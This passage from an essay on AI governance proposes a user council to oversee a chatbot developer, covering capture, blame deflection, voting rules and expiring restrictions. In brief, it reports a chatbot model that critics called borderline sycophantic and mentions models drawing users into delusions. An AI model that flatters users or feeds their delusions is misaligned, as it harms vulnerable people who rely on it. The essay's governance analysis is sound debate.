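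Suresh and colleagues note that companies avoid partnerships with advocacy groups and community boards partly because these can expose them to public criticism and regulation. A company could refuse to show a user council its incident figures for the same reason, rather than to protect secrets, even though criticism would be part of the council's job.

Capture is harder to prevent, because a developer can influence a council without breaking any rule. *Agentic AI* describes how capture happened in online advertising. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus, a popular ad blocker, began to let through ads that met its criteria, and charged larger advertisers for the service. Later an industry coalition co-founded by Google set standards for acceptable ads, and Google's browser enforced them from 2019. Consumers and the volunteers who maintained ad-blocking lists had no formal representatives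 in the coalition, and nobody outside it had a formal way to challenge its standards.

The volunteers' own list was harder to capture, because anyone who disagreed with it could copy it and run a different version. A user council could have a similar protection if its members answered to independent organisations that could replace them and criticise the council in public. Members could serve a single three-year term and agree not to work for the developer for two years afterwards. Even with these rules, members could still grow fond of the staff they meet every month. English activists faced the same risk of co-option, which no rule removed.

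A developer could also use the council to deflect blame, for instance by pointing out after a death that users had approved the safeguard that failed. The council should therefore publish its advice, its votes and any dissent, and the developer should not be able to claim its support without publishing the same documents. Members would also need the right to refuse a question, for instance when the company had already decided or had withheld the evidence, because the public would learn more from a refusal than from a reluctant approval.

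Even a user council that a company set up for appearances might do some good. De Troya and colleagues cite research which found that keeping algorithm registers made organisations more disciplined, as a kind of "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because officials had to find out which systems they were running. Similarly, a developer that had to send its council complaint figures every three months would at least have to compile them. But an audit could also make a company keep records, without asking people to relive a crisis.

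### When users prefer a harmful model

An uncomfortable objection to a user council is that users may want what harms them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that people were protesting the loss of GPT-4o partly because its replacement seemed cold, although critics had called the older model borderline sycophantic. A council of people who liked GPT-4o might have voted to keep it regardless of the evidence.

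The illustrative council would make that difficult. If all four members who relied on the product and all four drawn by lot wanted to keep a model, they would have eight of the 11 votes they needed. They would have to persuade at least three people from among those who had been through a crisis, the relatives and the non-users. Even then, they could only delay the withdrawal, and the panel could overrule them. Members would also have seen the incident data, unlike the people who signed petitions for GPT-4o.

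These safeguards do not settle who should decide when the risk falls mainly on adults who understand and accept it. A developer may think a lonely man would be better off without a chatbot he treats as a friend, and the man may know the risks and disagree. Psychiatric patients had good reason to distrust professionals who overruled them for their own good. The man's case for keeping the chatbot is weaker if the same model is drawing other users into delusions, or if children can easily reach it, because others then bear part of the risk.

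The council's power over new restrictions should therefore differ from its power over other changes. Somebody might die while the council delayed a restriction, but if it could do nothing, the developer could restrict users indefinitely in the name of safety. One compromise is to let a restriction take effect at once but expire after six months unless the developer shows the panel evidence that it works. During those months, the council could collect reports from the people affected, including any who had stopped confiding in the chatbot when they were in danger, because a developer that looked only at its own records might mistake their silence for an improvement.
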